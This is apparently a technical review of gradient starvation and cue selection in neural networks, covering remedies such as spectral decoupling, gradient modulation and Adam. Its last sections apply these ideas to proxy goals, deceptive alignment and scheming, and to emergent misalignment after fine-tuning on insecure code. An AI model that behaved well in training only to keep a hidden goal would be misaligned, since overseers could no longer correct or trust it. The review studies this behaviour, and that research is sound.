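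Results on handwritten digits are closer to what gradient starvation predicts. After one pass of texture-biased training, a small attention-based network that had first trained with 25% texture reliability classified 95.4% of conflicting digits by shape, compared with 48.0% for one that had seen perfect texture from the start. For a small convolutional network, the corresponding figures were 63.3% and 3.2%. Digit shapes are easier to learn than the objects in CIFAR-10, so the networks may have fitted the labels well enough by shape to slow their learning of texture. However, the digit dataset has fewer than 2,000 images, so one pass probably involves far fewer updates than a pass through CIFAR-10, and the results do not cover longer training. A fair comparison would train every network to equal confidence on both datasets, then run equal numbers of updates with perfect texture.

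### Introducing exceptions late

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* also varies the order of examples, but its easy cue is a one-feature rule that fits only six of the eight bugs. Learners saw five blocks of 48 bugs. The share of exceptions, the two bugs that break the rule, rose from none to half in the simple-to-complex order, fell in the complex-to-simple order, and stayed at a quarter in the control condition. Every bug appeared equally often overall.

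After training, the researchers classified each learner by the strategy that best described its answers. Among the 207 people, 65% of those in the simple-to-complex group followed the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44% in the control group and 19% in the complex-to-simple group. The corresponding shares for small networks trained on the same sequences were 51%, 41% and 29%.

The examples that the easy rule gets wrong still produce a strong signal, as in Chou and Hoang's lists of numbers. This could explain why the result is the opposite of what one might expect from gradient starvation, where learning the simple rule first should make the exceptions harder to learn. The paper does not use this explanation.

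Part of the difference was due to recency, because the groups had seen different shares of exceptions just before the test. When the researchers gave every network one more block with the same mix of bugs, the complex-to-simple order no longer did worse on exceptions. The advantage of the simple-to-complex order shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

A second experiment bears more directly on whether early learning can hold back a cue. The networks first learned to classify a different set of bugs, either by one feature or by an XOR rule on two features. After the one-feature task, their hidden layers varied along essentially one direction, with an effective dimension of 1.09, compared with 2.93 after the XOR task. Without a curriculum, the networks that began with one feature later did slightly worse on exceptions (70.8% compared with 73.8%). They also gained more from the simple-to-complex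 order (5.1 points compared with 1.8). This difference in gain vanished when the researchers froze the hidden layer, so it depended on changes in that layer. The same interaction between first task and training order appeared in an experiment with 1,027 people.

Gradient starvation shrinks the factor $1-p$ in a weight's gradient. The suggested mechanism instead shrinks the other factor, the rate at which the logit changes with the weight, because units in the compressed hidden layer that barely respond to a feature pass back little gradient for it. Early learning could therefore slow the learning of a second cue even on examples that the network gets wrong.

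The eight bugs and their labels were the same in all three conditions of the first experiment, so the complete rule was equally complex in each. A ranking of rules by complexity alone therefore cannot explain the differences between the groups. However, these differences were measured after only 240 examples, so they give little evidence about the outcome of longer training.

### Matching speed while complexity differs

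The remaining design requires two cues that a network learns equally fast when trained on each alone, but whose rules differ in length. Neither Hermann and colleagues nor Lampinen and colleagues matched cues this way. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows why matching is difficult even with very controlled data. Each cue is a list of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether the sum of a hidden half of those bits is odd or even. Stating the rule means specifying which half. There are 70 possible halves for 8 bits, 924 for 12 and 12,870 for 16, so this takes about 6.1, 9.9 and 13.7 bits. Longer lists also take longer to learn, so changing $d$ changes both the description length and the learning speed.

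The results on competing cues do not separate them either. In one experiment, an 8-bit cue that was right 85% of the time competed with another cue of varying length and reliability. With at least 80,000 training examples, both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) learned to use the better cue. In another experiment, five 6-bit cues were each right 60% of the time and a sixth cue was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted about 99.9% of the labels but failed to use the perfect cue once it was 10 bits long, or 14 bits when the weak cues had only 2 bits each. The simplest shortcuts therefore interfered least, which appears to be the reverse of what Qiu and colleagues found. However, the longer weak cues may also have made it easier to memorise the training set, because five 6-bit cues add 30 varying inputs to each example and five 2-bit cues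 add only 10.

In one of Paren's results, learning speed changed but the rule did not. With 10,000 training steps, a transformer fitted 89% of the labels for an 18-bit cue when trained on 8,000 distinct lists, but only 51% when trained on 80,000. With 100,000 steps, it learned the cue perfectly from the 80,000 lists. The larger, more varied training set increased the number of steps needed, although the rule and input size stayed the same. This result applies to one cue at a time. Dataset size would normally affect every cue in the data, so an experimenter could not use it to slow only one of them.

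Separate step sizes are a more promising tool. In the linear two-cue model, suppose the weight on shape takes steps nine times as large as the weight on colour. Both cues then add to the margin at the same rate, so each supplies half of it, whereas under equal steps the split is 9 to 1 in favour of colour. The inputs, the rules and the weights needed to use them are unchanged, so this change is due to speed alone. The split stays even however long training lasts, but adding weight decay and training to convergence returns it to 9 to 1, because step sizes do not move the minimum.

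The same comparison would be possible in a deeper network if each cue had its own inputs, as in Paren's lists. An experimenter could give the first-layer weights for each cue their own step size, and adjust the step sizes until a network needed the same number of steps to learn either cue alone. Training on both cues, with and without weight decay, would then show whether the network still preferred the shorter rule. If it did in both cases, the preference could not come from a difference in how fast the network learned each cue alone.

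## Training methods that slow the dominant cue

Giving each cue its own step size would test whether learning speed decides cue choice. Engineers already use several similar methods to make networks use cues that ordinary training neglects. When such a method works, we can attribute the earlier neglect to slow learning only if the method changed how fast the network learned the cues and left the training objective alone. A smaller step size slows the learning of a cue without moving the minimum of the loss, but a new penalty or extra weight on some training examples does move it, so the network might then have chosen differently at any learning speed.

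### A penalty on large logits

*Gradient Starvation* derives a remedy from its own theory. *Spectral decoupling* drops weight decay and penalises the squared logits instead. Since a logit and its margin have the same square, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i m_i^2 .$$

The matrix $U$ acts as a rotation, so $\sum_i m_i^2=\sum_j z_j^2$, where $z_j$ is the network's response to feature $j$. Weight decay penalizes each response by $z_j^2/s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the feature's strength, so the same response receives a smaller penalty when the feature is stronger. Under the new penalty, the amount depends only on the size of the response.

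The same change appears in the dual equation. Under weight decay, the best margins for given values of $\alpha$ are $\frac{1}{\lambda}US^2U^{\mathsf T}\alpha$, so each example's margin depends on every other example's $\alpha$. The logit penalty puts a factor $S^{-2}$ next to $S^2$. The two cancel, and $UU^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves

$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right).$$

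Each example now has its own equation. The cancellation holds for any coupling between the features, as long as the linearised network can set the margin of each training example separately, which requires at least as many weights as examples.

These equations are all identical, so every training example ends with the same margin $m^*$, which satisfies $\lambda m^* = 1/(1+e^{m^*})$ and is about 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$. The response to feature $j$ is $m^*\sum_i U_{ij}$, which does not depend on the strength of any feature. In the earlier illustration with two examples, weight decay gave responses in a ratio of 7 to 1 when the features were equally strong and 23 to 1 when the first was three times as strong. Spectral decoupling gives 7 to 1 in both cases.

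The method therefore changes the optimum by design. It does not restore the faded training signal, because the penalty reduces the signal from an example from $1-p$ to $(1-p)-\lambda m$ whenever the margin $m$ is positive.

The researchers also offer a more intuitive explanation. A network can reduce its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned, or by learning a new one. They argue that the penalty favours the new feature, because more confidence in the old one would make the network overconfident on all the examples it already gets right. But this applies only if the new feature is absent from some of those examples. In the two-cue model, colour and shape raise the margin on exactly the same images, so the penalty favours neither. Every combination of weights with $3w_1+w_2=m^*$ minimises the loss, and gradient descent from zero stops at the one where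 colour supplies nine tenths of the margin. Which minimum the model reaches therefore depends on learning speed, whereas weight decay had only one minimum.

### Coloured digits and hair colour

The main test used the paper's coloured digits, with random errors in the labels and the colours mostly reversed at test. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test set, and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. A network given only grey digits scored 73.0%. Two other methods, invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, scored 67.1% and 68.7%, but they require labels showing which of two differently coloured halves each training image came from, while spectral decoupling used the pooled images.

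The researchers then tested the networks on images with the digits removed and only the colour left. The ordinary network and the one trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, about what the colour rule gives when colour is right 10% of the time, so the second network still used colour. When the digits were present and the colours mostly reversed, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the one trained with spectral decoupling scored 67.2%, so the second had also learned shape and usually gave it more weight than colour. Its response to colour was also weaker. On the images without digits, its predictions had an entropy of 0.41, while the ordinary network was completely confident (0.00).

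The training accuracies are hard to explain by a change in learning speed. The colour rule alone gets about 85% of the training labels right, and ordinary training reached 91.1%, but spectral decoupling reached only 70.0%. Balancing the speeds at which the network learns the two cues would not by itself lower the accuracy this far, because more weight on colour would still reduce the cross-entropy. The penalty must have changed which solution was best. The 70.0% also conflicts with the linear theory, in which every training example has the same positive margin at the optimum, so the network would match every training label, including the incorrect ones.

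The timing of the penalty also suggests that the method did not work by teaching the network shape first. In the best setting, the researchers switched the penalty on only at training step 450, when the network had probably already learned colour, the easier cue. They found this setting by checking accuracy on the test environment, as the benchmark allows for all the methods compared. They say that access to the test environment is not a valid assumption in general, and that the results show only that the method gives some control over which features a network learns. They also note that ordinary overfitting begins at about step 450, so it might be possible to choose when to start the penalty without the test data.

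The second test used CelebA, whose 162,000 training photographs of celebrities show a correlation between hair colour and gender. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images. A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, was trained to classify hair as blond or dark. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender from 40.35% to 83.24%, and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%.

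For this task, the researchers changed the penalty to $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\hat y-\gamma)^2$, which pulls the logit $\hat y$ towards a target $\gamma$, and tuned $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ separately for each class to get the best worst-group accuracy. Treating the two classes differently can make a network predict "blond" more often, which would improve accuracy on blond men and lower it somewhat elsewhere, even if the network had learned nothing new about hair. The published comparison does not separate this effect from a reduction in starvation.

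Spectral decoupling also gave a curved boundary on the two crescents, where the standard remedies had failed. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% when an attacker could alter each image slightly to cause errors. The researchers attribute this to the network learning more features, but the experiment can't confirm that because the photographs contain no separately controlled cues. The method also has theoretical limits, since Lim and colleagues later proved that a strong logit penalty turns cross-entropy into squared error, under which large clusters of images still dominate.

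### Networks with two kinds of input

Some networks receive two kinds of input, called *modalities*, such as the picture and sound of a video. Each modality usually has its own part of the network, an *encoder*, so an engineer can slow the learning of one cue without slowing the other. This is much harder when both cues come from the same pixels, as colour and shape do.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a multi-modal network relies on the modality it learns fastest and then stops learning to use the other. They measured reliance by replacing one modality's information with its average and recording the relative drop in accuracy. In one hand-gesture recognition network, removing depth information reduced the colour-video branch's accuracy by 63%, while removing colour video reduced the depth branch's accuracy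 by only 1%.

Their most informative experiment gave networks two identical copies of one input. Many of the networks relied mostly on one copy, and which copy varied at random between runs. Identical cues have the same complexity and the same built-in learning speed, so neither property can explain which copy a network used. That must depend on the random starting weights or the random order of the examples. Complexity could still explain why a network uses one copy instead of both, since using one requires a simpler computation.

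To balance the modalities, Wu and colleagues tracked the size of the weight updates relative to the weights in different parts of the network. They call this measure "conditional learning speed", though it does not count the steps a network needs to learn each input. When the measure differed too much between modalities, the training algorithm took several *re-balancing steps*, in which one branch received no new information from the other.

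| Data | Best single-input network | Ordinary training | Re-balancing at random | Re-balancing guided by the speed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one grey and one coloured image | 99.1% | 45.3% | 74.1% | 91.0% |
| 3D objects, front and rear views | 89.3% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Hand gestures, depth and colour video | 77.6% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 80.2% |

The large gain was on the digits, where colour predicted the label in training but barely did so at test time. The gains on the natural data were small, and on the 3D objects the random version did as well as the version that measured speed.

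This method changes the objective as well as the speed. Each re-balancing step computes the loss of a branch that cannot use information from the other, so mixing these steps with ordinary ones, unlike ordinary training alone, favours networks in which each branch works alone. The measured gap in speed is also weak evidence that speed causes the imbalance, because a network that is ignoring an input will make small updates to the weights that carry it. Wu and colleagues found that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, made networks rely more heavily on one input. This suggests that a preference for fewer weights contributes to the imbalance.

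Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, come closer to changing speed alone. Their networks add the contributions of sound and vision to get the logits, so both encoders receive gradients that contain the same error term, as colour and shape do in the two-cue model. At each step, the program estimates how much probability each modality alone gives to the correct labels. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the leading modality's total to the other's, the program multiplies the gradient of the leading encoder by

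$$k = 1-\tanh(\alpha\rho),$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a ratio of 2, the factor is 0.24. A constant factor of that size would reduce colour's lead in the linear two-cue model from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

Like a smaller step size, throttling does not move the minima of the loss. A deep network has many minima, and throttling can lead training to a different one, as the speed explanation predicts. If throttling alone made networks use the neglected modality, that would be better evidence for the speed explanation than spectral decoupling or re-balancing.

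Peng and colleagues also added random noise to the gradients, because they expected throttling to reduce the natural randomness of training, which helps networks do well on new data. On CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 short clips in which actors express six emotions, their results were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sound only | 52.5% |
| Vision only | 41.9% |
| Both inputs, ordinary training | 51.7% |
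| Both inputs, throttling only | 59.0% |
| Both inputs, noise only | 60.2% |
| Both inputs, throttling and noise | 61.9% |

Noise alone, which does not target the leading modality, helped as much as throttling alone. On VGGSound, a much larger set of videos, noise alone raised accuracy from 49.1% to 50.3%, and adding throttling raised it only to 50.6%. A general improvement in training could therefore explain much of the gain. Throttling might also help by reducing overfitting in the leading encoder, which is a risk on the smaller dataset, with fewer than 7,000 training clips. The best evidence that throttling rebalanced the network is that the ratio $\rho$ fell during training on VGGSound and that new classifiers trained on each frozen encoder were more accurate with throttling. Even so, neither modality inside the joint network outperformed the best network trained on that modality alone.

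Later methods in this line change more than the size of the gradient. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, also drop the leading modality's features at random during the forward pass. This changes the objective, because the network must sometimes predict without those features. *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) turns the gradient towards a weighted average of the gradients each modality would produce alone. Those gradients need not be zero at a minimum of the joint loss, so the method can also change where training settles.

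In *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of gradient starvation to networks that classify items in a graph, such as products with text, pictures and links to other products. They prove that the expected gradient reaching the encoder of a weaker modality is at most

$$\eta\,|r|\,C,$$

where $r$ is the joint prediction error and $C$ is a bound on how strongly the encoder affects the output. The factor $\eta$ is 1 if the encoder connects directly to the output. If the signal passes through $L$ layers that average over neighbouring items, it is $a^L$, where $a$ is the share of its own features that an item keeps in each layer. With $a=0.5$ and two layers, the bound falls to a quarter.

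The term $|r|$ plays the same role as the fading factor $1-p$, so the bound formalises the usual argument for starvation. But it does not show that the weaker encoder is still undertrained once the joint error is small, because an upper bound does not determine how much the encoder learned earlier.

Their remedy gives each modality its own classifier and its own loss alongside the joint loss, so a confident answer based on text no longer shrinks the gradient from the picture's own loss. In the two-cue model, if colour and shape have separate losses and their outputs are averaged afterwards, shape reaches 99% confidence at $t\approx103$, exactly as it would alone. By then colour's margin is 6.8 and shape's is 4.6, so colour still determines the output when the two conflict. Its lead stays close to $\ln 9\approx2.2$ however long training lasts. Separate losses can therefore remove starvation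 entirely without changing the dominant cue. Where they do change a network's choice, the cause may be the new objective rather than the end of starvation.

### Using early learning to find the exceptions

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) use learning speed to identify shortcuts. They built data with two cues that agreed in 99% of the training images, and trained networks to predict one cue or the other. They tested the networks on images in which the cues were unrelated.

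| Label to learn | Competing cue | Accuracy after training on the 99% data | Accuracy after training on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object in a photograph | Type of image corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Type of image corruption | Object in a photograph | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that a competing cue harms a network only when it is easier to learn than the label. In their training curves, when colour was the competing cue, the loss on images that fitted the colour rule soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions first rose and began to fall only later. When the easier attribute was the label, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. The order of learning is clear, but colour is also simpler than digit shape by most measures, so the asymmetry fits the complexity account too.

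Their method trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that multiplies the usual gradient on each example by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Examples that it already gets right therefore count for more, which makes it rely even more on the shortcut. The second network learns from the same images, but with each image's loss multiplied by

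$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss of the deliberately biased network and $\ell_D$ is that of the second network. If the second network's loss is 0.5 on every image, an image that fits the shortcut and has $\ell_B=0.01$ gets a weight of 0.02, and an exception with $\ell_B=4$ gets 0.89.

When 0.5% of the training images broke the link between colour and digit, the method raised accuracy on digits with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. For hair colour in CelebA, it raised accuracy on the photographs that go against the correlation with gender from 52.5% to 81.2%. (*Gradient Starvation* lists the 81.2% as a worst-group accuracy in its comparison of methods, but it is the accuracy over all the conflicting photographs, so the worst group may have scored lower.) The method depended on exaggerating the first network's bias. When Nam and colleagues trained the first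 network with ordinary cross-entropy, it also learned some of the digit shapes, and the second network did no better on the coloured digits than a network with no correction.

The method's success shows that early learning is a good way to find the examples that fit a shortcut, but not that early learning caused the network to rely on it, because the weights change the data that the second network effectively sees. With the weights above and exceptions in 1% of the images, the exceptions supply about 31% of the total weight, so colour predicts the label correctly for only about 69% of the weighted data. Even a classifier unaffected by learning speed would rely on colour less. The method also needs some exceptions in the training data, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. If every low digit is red and every high digit is green, no image goes against the first network's bias, and reweighting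 the images cannot separate the cues.

### Optimisers that even out the steps

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients take steps of similar size to the others. Without the running averages, Adam becomes *sign descent*, in which every weight moves by the same amount at each step and its gradient determines only the direction.

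In the linear two-cue model, this makes both weights grow equally fast, so colour contributes three times as much as shape instead of nine times. When the model is 99% confident on both cues together, it is 76% confident on shape alone, compared with 61% under gradient descent. The factor $1-p$ no longer affects the updates, because it shrinks the gradient without changing its sign. Ordinary gradient starvation therefore cannot occur, and colour's remaining lead comes entirely from its larger input.

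Adam also changes the end state of training. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that Adam on separable data approaches a different maximum-margin solution, one that keeps the largest single weight small instead of the sum of squared weights. For the two-cue model, that solution has equal weights, which is again a 3 to 1 split. If a network used more shape under Adam, learning speed and the optimum would therefore explain the result equally well.

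Vasudeva and colleagues prove a stronger difference between the two optimisers for a network with one hidden layer. Their data have one negative cluster and two positive clusters, one above the other. A straight line based on horizontal position separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends to use vertical position too. Under gradient descent, all the hidden units align with the horizontal direction, so the boundary is straight. Under sign descent, the units for the positive class split between two diagonal directions, so the boundary bends. The paper also proves that, under some conditions on the clusters, a bent boundary of this kind makes fewer errors on new data.

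The theorem assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the margin. With a linear loss, every example contributes the same signal however confident the network becomes, yet gradient descent still ends with the simpler rule. A preference for simple rules can therefore arise from the way gradient descent turns the weights, without the usual kind of gradient starvation. However, the vertical position is not a redundant cue in these data, because no single threshold on it separates the classes.

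In their experiments, Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on several tasks with shortcuts, including CelebA, the pasted digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues, and the Boolean lists of Qiu and colleagues. But Adam did not produce a curved boundary on the two crescents in *Gradient Starvation*. Peng and colleagues found that it did about two points worse than gradient descent on each of three video datasets, though they kept the other settings the same for both optimisers, which may have put Adam at a disadvantage. The benefit probably depends on the data and on how well each optimiser is tuned.

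Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's update as a matrix and rescales it so that all its singular values are equal. This should help when different cues push the weights in different directions, for example when a rare class depends on a cue that few examples contain. It would not help with the two-cue model, because every training image pushes the weights in the same direction, three parts colour to one part shape. The update has only one singular direction, so rescaling changes its length but not this ratio, and colour still supplies nine tenths of the margin.

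## What the two accounts imply about the goals training selects

In reinforcement learning, a system called an *agent* learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*. An agent can face the same ambiguity as the digit classifier. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game where a gold coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Going right was a *proxy*, a target that coincided with the intended one throughout training.

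Hubinger and others worry that more capable systems will pick up proxy goals in the same way. If the complexity account is right, one can predict the goal by listing those that would earn the full reward and finding the simplest. If learning speed determines the goal, one also needs to know what the agent learns first, because the first proxy good enough to earn the reward removes the pressure to learn the intended goal.

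### When a proxy already earns the full reward

Suppose the agent goes right with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a logit, and otherwise goes left. It earns 1 if it reaches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. When the coin is on the right, the expected reward is $p$. Policy-gradient methods move each weight $w$ in the direction that raises the expected reward, and here that gradient is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}.$$

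At the start, with $p=0.5$, the factor is 0.25. Once the agent goes right 99% of the time, the factor is 0.0099, so the weights that could have learned to detect the coin get about one twenty-fifth of their original signal.

The result also holds for more than two actions. The policy gradient is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the reward times the gradient of the action's log-probability. Without the reward, that average is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. So if every action the agent ever takes earns the same reward, the gradient is exactly zero, whatever goal the agent is pursuing.

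The obvious remedy is to move the coin in some levels. Hubinger assumes that enough training of this kind would teach an agent what its designers want. But exceptions help an agent less than they help a classifier, as the factors for the two cases show:

| Probability of going right | Classifier, coin on the right | Classifier, coin on the left | Agent, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
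| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

A classifier's label gives the correct answer even when the network is confidently wrong, but an agent gets a reward only for what it tries. An agent that nearly always goes right rarely discovers that going left would have earned a reward. If the coin is on the left in one level out of ten, and the agent has so far learned only about direction, its best policy is always to go right. As its confidence rises, the signal for the coin fades towards zero, whereas a classifier with 10% exceptions would keep 36% of the signal. Engineers often add a bonus for varied actions, which limits how confident the agent becomes.

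Once a policy earns the full reward, the reward gradient is zero and no longer changes it. This applies equally to a policy that pursues the intended goal. Weight decay still acts, however, and in the linearised theory of gradient starvation it led to the same endpoint regardless of the order of learning.

### High and low path dependence

Hubinger and Hebbar (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. When path dependence is extremely high, features learned early "screen off" the need for other features and can remove their gradients, so no static measure of the finished network, such as simplicity, can predict which network training will produce. When it is extremely low, the order of learning doesn't matter. These extremes correspond roughly to the speed and complexity accounts, respectively.

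Hubinger applies both accounts to *deceptive alignment*, in which a system has a long-term goal other than its designers' and behaves well in training so that training will not change it. This system would look the same in training as one that shares the designers' goal. He compares the choice between the two systems to the case of a classifier that learns blue and red shapes and "always" generalises by colour, because colour is "simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement". That phrase combines the two accounts, but he then argues from each separately.

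If path dependence is high, Hubinger expects an agent to learn rough proxies early and to understand its own training later. By then, it knows what its designers want better than its proxies reflect. Training could close this gap by correcting the proxies one mistake at a time, or by turning them into long-term goals. An agent that wanted gold coins forever would have a reason to do whatever training rewards, so its performance would improve at once. Hubinger argues that the proxies then "crystallize", because any long-term goal would earn the same reward and only regularisation could still change the goal.

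With low path dependence, he compares the finished systems. The intended goal may take many bits to specify, whereas a deceptive system needs only some long-term goal, and there are very many of those. He concedes that deceptive systems do worse on speed, meaning running time rather than learning speed. He leans slightly towards low path dependence and concludes that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low.

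A weakness of the second argument is that nobody has tested its complexity measure on this case. Hubinger counts the bits in a goal, but the argument from random weights concerns the volume of weight space that produces the whole system, including whatever reasoning connects the goal to good behaviour. He also says he doesn't know whether the gap is nearer ten bits or ten thousand.

### The order in which goals and other capacities arise

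Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such systems schemers and puts the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level system that understands its situation and comes out of ordinary training methods. He argues that "path dependence" covers at least three questions:

- whether different random starting weights change the result;
- whether small changes to the training procedure change it;
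- whether it matters that training has to build a network step by step instead of jumping straight to an end state.

Only the last of these is the dispute between learning speed and complexity. Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised differently after the same further training. Carlsmith points out that this is compatible with the finding of Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent resembles drawing weights at random until they fit, since separate random draws would also differ.

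Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes matters, and he thinks scheming is more likely if it does. When only the finished systems are compared, he expects schemers to lose because they need computation for extra reasoning. Hubinger compares the same properties and reaches the opposite conclusion, so the complexity account alone does not settle the question.

Much of Carlsmith's argument concerns *situational awareness*, a system's understanding that it is in training and how that training works. If a bad goal forms before situational awareness, the system will act on it openly, and designers can penalise it. But they might miss some bad goals, and a system that has learned from large amounts of text may be close to situational awareness before this correction begins. If awareness comes first and the system's goal still doesn't earn the full reward, training might shift the system to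 the nearest goal that does. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that this would be a schemer's goal, since there are so many such goals. But earlier training would have pointed the system roughly at the intended goal, which may be nearer as a result.

He also objects that gradient descent would change "coins in this episode" to "coins for ever" only if each small step along the way raised the reward, and it isn't clear that it would. If a proxy already earns the full reward, the policy gradient doesn't push the agent towards scheming. So on a speed account, training can leave an agent with a crude but harmless proxy as easily as with a dangerous one.

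### What digit classifiers can and cannot tell us about goals

The training signal fades in the same way in any network, however large, that learns by gradient descent on these objectives. The ranking of colour over shape can't be extended to goals in the same way. Untrained networks already pass colour through to their hidden layers, but nobody knows how readily a network represents a long-term goal, or how to measure that goal's strength as the starvation theory defines it.

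Experimenters also cannot easily make the equivalent of a red 7, because telling a deceptive system from an aligned one would require a situation in which the deceptive one believed it could safely act on its own goal. Hubinger expects such traps to work on early systems but fail on more capable ones.

Large language models also differ from most of the classifiers in that engineers usually fine-tune them, starting from weights that already encode a great deal. A cue or goal can then be quick to learn because it is close to something the model already does. Fine-tuning experiments can test this.

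### Narrow and general misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. This is a problem of redundant cues. For example, if every harmful answer in a training set is medical advice, "answer harmfully" and "answer harmfully about medicine" fit the data equally well.

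A model with two weights can learn a general harmful tendency and a purely medical one at once. Suppose it starts with a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer on any question. One weight raises the logit for harmful answers on every topic, and the other raises it only on medical questions. Training on medical questions gives both weights the same gradient, so by the time the model answers them harmfully 99% of the time, each weight has supplied half of the change in the logit. On other topics, the chance of a harmful answer has risen to about 24%. Keeping the effect purely medical would require the medical weight to supply the whole change, which would double the sum of squared weights.

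Real models can also learn the narrow behaviour. In the post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo describe training models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. They did this by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities in other domains, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), reports that the general solution is "measurably more stable and more efficient" than the narrow one. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, this means that the general solution has smaller weights and holds up better when the weights are perturbed. The paper also reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason for caution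 about predicting the goals of future systems.

Efficiency and stability are properties of finished solutions, so these results favour an explanation that compares those solutions over one based on the order in which the network learns them. They resemble the flatness that Scimeca and colleagues measured around colour solutions. But they fit both a preference for small weights and a preference for short rules, since "always" is also a shorter rule than "only in medicine". They don't rule out learning speed either, because a solution that needs only small weight changes is probably quick to reach.

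In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other outcomes. They did not find strong runs with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, which is mild evidence against path dependence. However, a schedule that changes the step size for all weights together would not change which of two cues is learned faster, and in the linear two-cue model it would leave the 9 to 1 split intact. Zhang and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on particular questions, so the starting weights matter.

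The phenomenon may be less stable than these comparisons assume. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in response length, which had apparently served as an extra cue. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

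### Supplying the trait in the prompt

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a way to make a model learn one of two redundant traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on the unaltered data learned both traits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead had the opposite effect.

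Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model generally. If the instruction raises the probability that the model answers in Spanish from 0.001 to 0.99, the fading factor $1-p$ falls from 0.999 to 0.01. This resembles gradient starvation, with the instruction as the cue that already accounts for the labels. In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) support Tan and colleagues' suggestion with the finding that prompts which elicited a behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning were better at preventing the model from learning it.

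One of Tan and colleagues' experiments also bears on complexity. They first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to learn that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before this training. The second round of training used the same data and allowed the same rules with or without the first round, so a complexity ranking that ignores what the network already knows cannot explain the difference. Prequential codelength can explain it because it depends on the learner. The result for Alice was weaker, for unclear reasons.

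The explanation fits emergent misalignment less well. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced general misalignment in three settings, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction. If the instruction had made the insecure code fully expected, the training signal for writing it would have faded too. In similar experiments, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the bad behaviour from the original model, possibly because it refused harmful requests. A prompt that doesn't elicit a behaviour cannot remove much of its loss. Tan and colleagues propose instead that the instruction accounts for the apparent malice in the data, so the model's general character doesn't have to change.

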